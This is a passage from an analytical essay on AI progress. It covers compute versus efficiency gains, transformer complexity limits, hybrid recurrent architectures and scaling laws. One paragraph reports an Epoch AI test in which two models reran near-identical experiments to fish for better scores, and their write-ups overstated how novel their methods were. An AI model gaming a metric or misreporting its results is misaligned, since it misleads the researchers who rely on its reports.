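To see how much of the improvement the factor of 320 can explain, it has to be set beside an estimate of efficiency: how much less computation a later model needs to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the statistical method behind the Epoch index. Its basic assumption is that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

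$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

$\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. (These letters are unrelated to those in the scaling law.) Because the benchmarks have models in common, the method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues then compared models of similar ability from different years and found that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

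Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the required computation halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

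More computation and greater efficiency multiply each other, so their logarithms add, and the share due to raw computation is

$$\frac{\ln G_C}{\ln G_C + \ln G_A}$$

where $G_C$ is the growth in computation and $G_A$ the growth in efficiency. With $G_C = 320$ and six years of progress, the three estimates give very different answers.

| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Share due to raw computation |
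|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 44× | 60% |
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | 2.8× | 512× | 48% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | about 47,000× | 35% |

These shares are rough. Computation would account for a smaller share of the progress if the model were trained with well below $10^{26}$ operations, and a larger share if it were trained with more. Patel and Han's models used at most $10^{19}$ operations, some 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so their experiments would miss techniques that help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help only at large scale. The calculation also leaves out the extra computation that models now use to answer. Still, it's hard to find plausible numbers that attribute nearly all of the progress to computation, or nearly none.

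"Efficiency" is also a broad category, covering anything that raises ability without raising computation. The largest item in Patel and Han's experiment is better text, and filtering web pages more carefully is neither a larger model nor a new theory of intelligence. Some of the newer methods rely on capable models. The forum reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques that developers of open models have published, including using a language model to rephrase training texts on knowledge and mathematics. It credits Muon, a different procedure for adjusting the parameters, with a twofold gain by itself.

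The cost of running models has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites earlier estimates of annual declines from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Such figures are a poor guide to what produced the ability, because cheaper chips and price competition also lower the cost, and developers often train a small model on the output of a large one that had to be built first.

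Ideas are also hard to separate from computation because computation helps to find them. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure as $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A good part of that must go to serving customers, but individual training runs have not grown nearly as fast, and the rest could pay for many experiments. This is Branwen's argument about trial and error, applied to a whole company. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) accordingly calls the scaling of computation the key to AI progress, while accepting that algorithms and data matter. Kaplan and Epoch AI differ less than they seem to, because Kaplan is describing what went into the models and Epoch AI is describing what made the improvements possible. Nobody can rerun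 the period with 2020's computers, so we can't know how many of the ideas would have appeared anyway.

### What is public about the leading models

OpenAI described GPT-3's design in full. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it said that the model was a transformer but withheld its size, training computation and data. Such secrecy has since become normal. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google described a mixture-of-experts transformer but did not give the number of parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the layer designs of their current models.

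Outsiders estimate the size of models from their prices and speeds, with wide margins of error. After Anthropic's statement about $10^{26}$ operations, Nesov lowered a guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. Even an evaluator with privileged access can publish only part of what it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

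Open models are easier to inspect, and many are mixture-of-experts transformers or hybrids that keep some attention layers. The leading closed models probably belong to the same family, but this is an inference, so a critic could fairly object to citing the Riemann proof as an established achievement of the plain 2017 transformer.

### Whether models can supply the next idea

If progress depends on new ideas, it matters whether the models can produce them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, without internet access, and told them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model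 had seen the paper on that method.

Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups overstated how new the methods were. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best result by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

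This is one task, and it excludes the usual arrangement, which METR assessed, in which people choose the direction and models do much of the labour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a less dramatic explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up once, roughly twofold, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and progress in Anthropic's sped up once by about the same amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

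### Earlier predictions

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was about general intelligence, not the ability to prove theorems or finish freelance projects, so the results of 2026 do not settle it. People are mistaken when they cite the survey, as they often do, as a vote against language models or a forecast that has already failed. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also loose. A respondent who doubted scaling, and who regarded reinforcement learning on long chains of thought as a new approach in early 2025, could take the progress since then as confirmation.

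Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen had named as a leading believer in the strong hypothesis, has moved away from it. In December 2024 he predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. That prediction fitted OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss through 2025, but it looks wrong, or at least premature, because that loss has fallen fast since early 2026. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research", now with big computers. That claim has held up better. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, research has been driving progress, although much of it has improved the existing kind of model. Sutskever was talking about a more basic problem, that models generalise much worse than people.

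Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as large an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, presents this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, since Altman had said fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. However, in the quoted words Altman claims only that a better architecture probably exists, not that AGI is impossible without one. According to Branwen, transformers improved on LSTMs mainly in efficiency, so a person can accept both Altman's bet and the scaling hypothesis.

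Marcus also lists Demis Hassabis among those who have lost faith in pure scaling. Hassabis has said there is about a 50% chance that one or more major ideas are still missing. But in 2020 Branwen described him as the main defender of the weak hypothesis, which holds that several new algorithms are needed, so his estimate is a move towards scaling from that position.

Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that the sceptics are right. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks how long the missing idea would take to arrive. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance of waiting longer than another $t$ years is

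$$P(T > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander therefore thinks that even someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that language models are the wrong route should take seriously the possibility of AGI around 2030. He expects the wait to be shorter than the formula suggests, because the field has many more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them.

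His other argument is that new paradigms have historically let scaling continue after an old one stopped producing gains. He argues that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then apply their enormous computing resources to whichever one worked. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 is a good example, since capability kept rising through reinforcement learning while pretraining loss hardly changed. But reinforcement learning kept the pretrained network in place, so the example is weaker evidence about how quickly a company could replace the network itself.

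Lindy's law is also a weak basis for predicting a date. Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1977 would have put even odds on another advance by 1987, and a 23% chance on no advance until 2010 or later. A sceptic can accept every step of Alexander's calculation and still believe that the missing idea is decades away, though Alexander can reply that nobody should rely on it taking that long.

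## What transformers can and cannot compute

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add successive steps. Some problems appear to need more successive steps as the input grows. A transformer that has to answer immediately should fail on those problems once the input is long enough.

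### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. If the gates on each level operate at once, the depth is the time the circuit takes. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits suit transformers better than the older theory of grammars and automata, because attention layers are parallel stages of computation.

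Two classes of problems matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can take any number of inputs and include threshold gates, which check whether at least $k$ inputs are "yes". Such circuits can count, take a majority vote and multiply.
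- **NC1** allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. Each gate has at most two inputs. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in a single pass. This is mainly because each attention layer computes weighted sums over the text, and threshold circuits can add any number of terms in a fixed number of levels. A layer therefore corresponds to a few levels of circuit, and a fixed number of layers to a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have a precision proportional to $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. Earlier papers had proved that transformers can carry out any computation, but only with infinitely precise numbers, whereas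 real models use 16 or 32 bits.

The theorem alone doesn't show that any problem in NC1 is too hard for a transformer. That also requires TC0 to be smaller than NC1. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but this was still unproven in January 2026, when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) called it a fundamental open problem. Such questions may be settled soon. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, along with other limits that had resisted proof for decades. Aaronson doesn't list any result on TC0 versus NC1. If the two classes are equal, the argument against transformers in the next example loses its basis.

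### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction swaps the cups in two positions.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B A E D C |

If the first two instructions trade places, the final order is B C A D E instead. The result depends on the sequence of the instructions, not just on how often each occurs, which makes this a state-tracking task. It needs very little memory, since seven bits can record which of the 120 possible orders the five cups are in. But someone who follows the instructions one at a time needs a step for every swap.

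A transformer can read all the instructions at once, so it could save time by combining them in pairs. The first two instructions together fill positions 1 to 5 with the cups from positions 3, 2, 5, 4 and 1. The last two fill them with the cups from positions 2, 5, 3, 4 and 1. Combining these two rearrangements gives B A E D C in two rounds instead of four. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Each round uses the results of the one before, so more rounds need more layers, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list of swaps.

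This method is a typical NC1 computation, with a depth that grows logarithmically. A method that needs only a fixed number of rounds is unlikely to exist. In 1986 the mathematician David Barrington showed that any problem in NC1 can be turned into one of combining rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth circuit for the cups would therefore give a fixed-depth circuit for everything in NC1, contrary to the conjecture.

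The number five matters because there are fixed-depth shortcuts for fewer cups. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a threshold circuit can work out by counting. The shortcuts for three and four cups are more complicated. The familiar three-cup game therefore illustrates state tracking well, but the theory doesn't show that a transformer can't solve it.

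Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a transformer cannot solve in one pass under similar conjectures, including solving systems of linear equations and planning a sequence of actions. They stress that these limits apply to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may do well on short ones. For example, if each round of pairing in the cup problem took two layers, a 32-layer model could in principle handle $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, swaps. When a model of that size fails on a few dozen, it is more likely that the model did not learn the method in training than that it reached this limit.

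### What a chain of thought adds

These limits apply to a single pass. With a chain of thought, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each step is easy and the number of steps grows with the number of swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They compare transformers with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before it answers an input of length $n$. Then

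$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ those it can solve with the given amount of tape. The left side means that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of the machine by writing $t$ tokens. In the proof, the text serves as the machine's memory, and the transformer uses attention to retrieve the information for the current step. The right side limits how much the extra text can help. Separately, a Turing machine can provably simulate the transformer in roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps.

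| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any task with a fixed number of possible states, including the five cups |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether a network of one-way links connects two points |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

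The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. It assumes a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects and ignores the rest. The upper limits do not depend on this idealisation.

Writing out intermediate steps can take a lot of computation. A model that tracks a thousand swaps by writing five letters after each one produces about 5,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would use $7 \times 10^{14}$ operations on a job that takes an ordinary program a few thousand. An algorithm that needs $n^2$ steps would require 100 million tokens for an input of length 10,000. The model must also generate the tokens one after another, so more hardware cannot shorten the wait much. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect long polynomial computations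 to be impractical with a large transformer.

The extra computation is acceptable for many tasks, and a model with a programming tool can avoid it by writing a short program that tracks the cups through the thousand steps on an ordinary processor. The proofs therefore show only that a system built on a transformer can't track the five cups if it must answer at once.

### The opposite weakness of recurrent networks

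A recurrent network tracks the cups easily, because it can update the current order in its memory at every token. A counting argument explains why it has trouble recalling exact details from a long text.

Suppose the text is a list of $m$ random bits, followed by a question about one of them. There are $2^m$ possible lists, but if the network's memory holds $s$ bits, it can be in at most $2^s$ states when the question arrives. When $m$ is larger than $s$, at least two lists must leave the network in the same state. If the question is about a position where those lists differ, the network gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. A transformer avoids this problem because its memory grows with the text.

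*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that a chain of thought makes a recurrent network more powerful but still leaves it exponentially weaker than a transformer that also uses one. A recurrent network can generate a chain of thought of any length but can't reliably look up what it wrote earlier.

### How Gated DeltaNet updates its memory

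Recurrent networks differ in how well they track state. Some early linear designs, such as Mamba, are confined to TC0 just as transformers are, because their update rules are too simple. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, has a richer rule. Its memory is a matrix $S$, which links keys to values. For each token, the layer computes a key $k_t$ of length one, which acts as an address, and a value $v_t$ to store there. The standard update is

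$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. For the key $k_t$, the faded memory returns $\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t$. The layer subtracts this from the new value and writes the difference with a strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The closer $\beta_t$ is to 1, the more of the old value the new one replaces. The layer reads the memory by multiplying it by a query.

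Merrill and colleagues use a version that doubles the correction to the old contents:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Suppose the two stored numbers are 3 and 7 and the key is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If nothing fades, no new value arrives and $\beta_t$ is close to 1, the standard rule replaces both numbers with their average, 5, so their original order cannot be recovered in later steps. The doubled rule swaps them exactly, giving 7 and 3. With five stored numbers and a key that picks out two of them, the same operation swaps any two cups.

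The doubled version is called Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction, here the difference between the two numbers. In the standard rule this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the difference can shrink but never change sign. In the doubled rule the factor can fall to almost −1, which reverses the difference and so swaps the numbers.

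The update is still linear in the old memory, so hardware can combine many updates in pairs during training, like the cup instructions above. In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would probably have similar limits. Gated DeltaNet with the doubling is a partial exception, because it can track state and gives up little parallelism in practice. Several open hybrid models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without the doubling, so the result does not apply to them.

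### What a hybrid can do that neither part can

Merrill and colleagues define a task, state-based recall, that needs both abilities. The input contains a list of bits, five variables that each hold a position in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The model must report the bit at the position the first variable holds after the swaps. If that variable starts at 36 and ends at 12, the answer is the twelfth bit. Ordinary programs do something similar when they change variables and then use them to look things up.

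A hybrid can solve this for any number of bits and swaps. Its recurrent layers can carry out the swaps and attention can then fetch the bit, or attention can first fetch all five bits and the recurrent layers can then swap the bits themselves. A fixed-depth transformer cannot do the swaps, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, and a recurrent network cannot hold an arbitrarily long list.

Another theorem concerns models given blank tokens after the input, which add positions to compute in but no information. With enough of these tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0, while a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, such as working out whether a long expression made of "true", "false", "and" and "or" is true. The proof uses Barrington's theorem to show that attention can translate each NC1 problem into a series of swaps of five objects, which Gated DeltaNet then carries out.

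Ye and colleagues prove a result in the other direction. Their task is a chain of lookups in which each result determines where to look next. For a chain of length $L$, a fairly narrow transformer with $L+1$ attention layers is enough, but a hybrid with only $L-1$ attention layers fails even if $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent layers follow each of them. For $L = 2$, three attention layers are enough, but one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers is not. This proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. The result is consistent with the Olmo Hybrid theorems, since long chains of lookups require attention and tracking swaps requires recurrence.

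However, the theorem has little direct bearing on real models. It applies only when the network's width, measured as heads times dimension times bits of precision, is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$. For $L = 2$ and a text of a million tokens, this limit is about 1.01, while a real model's width is in the thousands or more. Proofs that hold only for enormous inputs can show which kind of layer a task needs, but not whether a particular model will fail.

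### Tests on short programs

Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid on short programs that ended with a question, and measured how often each answered correctly without a chain of thought. They also trained versions of the Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid without negative eigenvalues. The percentages are for the longest tests, with 128 updates, 128 stored bits, or both.

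| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Falls rapidly with length | Near perfect | Falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet | Near perfect | 68% | Falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 22% | 67% | Similarly weak |
| Hybrid | Near perfect | Perfect | Near perfect |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36% | Perfect | 57% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

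The results closely match the theory. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model does little better than chance at state tracking, and the hybrid loses most of its advantage. Recall hardly changes, as expected if attention is responsible for it.

The theorems still cannot be the full explanation, because the tests are short. Combining 128 updates in pairs takes only seven rounds, which a transformer of moderate depth could in principle manage. A list of 128 bits should also fit easily in a recurrent network's memory, which holds many more than 128 numbers. Both models failed at tasks of a size they could probably represent, so the proofs seem to be a good guide to what is hard for each architecture to learn, even at sizes well below its strict limits.

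### Why recurrent models still need attention

*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found the same gap between capacity and learning in much larger models. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of text. Some were transformers, and the others were recurrent models, which included Mamba2 and improved versions of Gated DeltaNet and the simpler gated linear attention. The recurrent models matched or beat the transformers on the usual tests of knowledge and common sense.

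A simple retrieval task gave a very different result. The model reads five sentences that each state a person's birth year, separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and has to give the first person's year. Every model scored at least 99% without the Wikipedia text. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter models as the amount of text increases.

| Unrelated tokens | Best recurrent model | Better transformer |
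|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.2% | At least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 68.2% | Over 97% |
| 4,000 | 50.2% | 94.6% |

Scores among the smallest recurrent models fell as low as 72.5% with only 500 tokens of unrelated text, and no recurrent model scored above 73.3% with 2,000 tokens. One 8-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet beat a transformer on the standard tests, 67.9 to 67.1, but with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text it retrieved the right year 68% of the time, compared with 98% for the transformer.

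Limited memory is an unlikely cause. Each recurrent layer in the largest models stores about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu suggests that the difficulty is in learning what to keep. The question comes last, so a recurrent model has to preserve the years through thousands of other tokens before anything indicates that they matter. A transformer keeps every token and can search for the year once it has read the question. Popular tests miss this weakness because they require recalling an odd sentence about a "magic number", which is easy to retain because it stands out from the surrounding text.

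The recurrent models generally improved with size, and Allen-Zhu does not rule out that better data or much longer training would close the gap. But with the same amount of training, they learned retrieval far more slowly than transformers, which may be why successful hybrids keep some attention layers. The study did not test that explanation with a full-scale hybrid.

It also gives a reason to be careful with claims based on what an architecture can express. Gated DeltaNet, which has an elaborate update rule, at first outperformed gated linear attention on standard tests. The gap nearly vanished when both models received Canon layers, small additions that mix each token with the three before it. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the benefit had come from mixing nearby tokens, and writes that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". These models lacked negative eigenvalues and the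 study did not test state tracking, so the finding does not contradict the Olmo Hybrid results. It does show that an update rule that is better on paper may help for a different reason than its designers intended.

Transformers had a learning problem of their own. In a harder version of the task, the text gives three people's birth years and then matches three other people to them, for example with "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." The model must give Bob's year without writing anything first. Two successive lookups are well within what a transformer can compute, yet almost every model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came in between. Exploratory hybrids were no more reliable. A chain of thought would split the problem into two easy steps,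 identifying the person whose birth year Bob shares and then looking up that person's year.

### Which "dead end" the proofs support

The proofs support one of the five meanings of "dead end", the claim that some computations are out of reach, and only for a transformer that answers in a single pass. Within that scope they are stronger than any experiment because they cover every possible setting of the parameters, so more training text cannot remove the limit. Greater depth can only push the limit back, and companies have not relied on added depth. Jakub Pachocki put the depth of OpenAI's most advanced models at less than twice that of GPT-4, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Companies have instead trained their models to write long chains of thought, an approach the theory also supports.

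A critic can fairly reply that a chain of thought takes more computation than a recurrent layer, which does the same work in one step per token. A chain of thought is also unavailable during ordinary pretraining, when a model has to predict the value of a variable in a program without writing out the steps. These are good reasons to add recurrent layers to transformers, or to reuse the same layers several times, as looped transformers do. But they are weak grounds for abandoning attention, because the purely recurrent models failed at the more basic task of recalling a birth year from a few pages earlier.

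## Whether a new architecture changes how fast models improve with compute

A hybrid model can do some things in one pass that a plain transformer can't, but a developer choosing between them also wants to know how much training each needs to reach the same ability. Much of the dispute is about whether a rival architecture improves the coefficient or the exponent of the scaling law. A better coefficient reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and a company can do without that. But the lead from a better exponent grows with the training budget, so it would eventually force the company to switch, even if transformers could in principle do every task.

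### The compute multiplier

For any training budget $C$, a developer can choose the number of parameters and the number of tokens that give the lowest loss. Putting that best choice into the scaling law leaves a formula in compute alone:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

$E$ is the floor as before, $K$ is the coefficient and $\gamma$ is the exponent. The corrected Chinchilla values give $\gamma = 0.178$. Solving for $C$ gives the compute a design needs to reach a chosen loss:

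$$C(L) = \left(\frac{K}{L-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The compute multiplier is this quantity for the old design divided by the same quantity for the new one. If the two designs differ only in their coefficients, the multiplier is $(K_{\text{old}}/K_{\text{new}})^{1/\gamma}$ at every loss. Because $\gamma$ is small, the exponent $1/\gamma$ is large, so a coefficient only 5% lower gives a multiplier of 1.33.

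If the new design has a better exponent, the multiplier grows in proportion to $C^{\gamma_{\text{new}}/\gamma_{\text{old}}-1}$, where $C$ is the new design's budget. For example, if its exponent is 10% better than the transformer's and the two perform equally at $10^{20}$ operations, the transformer needs twice as much compute to match it at $10^{23}$ and four times as much at $10^{26}$. The new design also becomes better than one with a fixed 1.8-fold advantage over the transformer once budgets have grown about 360-fold from $10^{20}$. Its advantage grows without limit, but becomes decisive only at very large budgets.

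Both calculations assume that the designs have the same loss floor. If one has a lower floor, it will eventually reach a lower loss as compute grows, whatever the exponents are, because no amount of compute can bring the other's loss below its own floor.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The transformer itself is the best historical case of a changed exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs across a range of sizes. They were an LSTM, which is an older type of recurrent network, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer with older choices for four components, including the activation function and position encoding. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4 nats. The two transformers improved with compute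 at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

Gundlach and colleagues then used these curves to reconstruct progress in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their estimate of a large compute budget in 2023. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the later shift to training smaller models on more text accounts for a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both produce larger gains with more compute.

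The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, training that transformer would take about $10^{17}$ operations, roughly 1/100,000 of the compute the figure applies to. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way. They also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their LSTM had a single layer and reflects practice before 2017, so the result is a poor guide to newer recurrent networks.

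Even so, the result weakens the view that recurrent networks would have matched transformers a little later. A 352-fold gap would turn a training run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations into one of $4.6 \times 10^{24}$. The result also gives critics of the transformer a precedent, since one change of architecture probably did alter how fast models improve with compute. And because the transformer's advantage was smallest in the smallest models, a rival with a better scaling exponent could look no better than a transformer, or even worse, at the scales most researchers can afford.

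The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain about 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

### What Olmo Hybrid saved

Few studies have compared a hybrid with a transformer at a useful size under nearly equal conditions. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, with Olmo Hybrid 7B. In Olmo 3, three out of four layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in the rest. The two models have 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters, process tokens at about the same speed, and were each trained on up to six trillion tokens.

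Olmo Hybrid reached the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5, and matched its MMLU score with 49% fewer, a multiplier of about 2. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice science but slightly worse at code and general question answering. Further training on selected data removed those deficits on the main tests, though not on a separate coding test. On a test of retrieval from 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 against the transformer's 70.9, but about eight of those 14 points came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. With the transformer's method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

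Two runs at one size can't show whether an architecture changes the scaling law's coefficient or its exponent. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions of the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet, in seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. They measured each at five amounts of text, from half to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 data points per design. When they let all five constants in the scaling law vary, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The fitted values imply compute exponents of 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid.

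They then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and fitted the rest again. The data coefficient $B$ came out at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. To find what this is worth, hold the other terms of the law equal and ask how much text each design needs to bring the penalty $B/D^{0.22}$ down to the same value:

$$\frac{D_{\text{transformer}}}{D_{\text{hybrid}}} = \left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

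A coefficient 12% lower therefore means that a model of a given size needs about 43% less text and 43% less compute. The uncertainty grows in the same way. The ratio between the amounts of text needed is 1.1 at the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals and 3.0 at the farthest ends.

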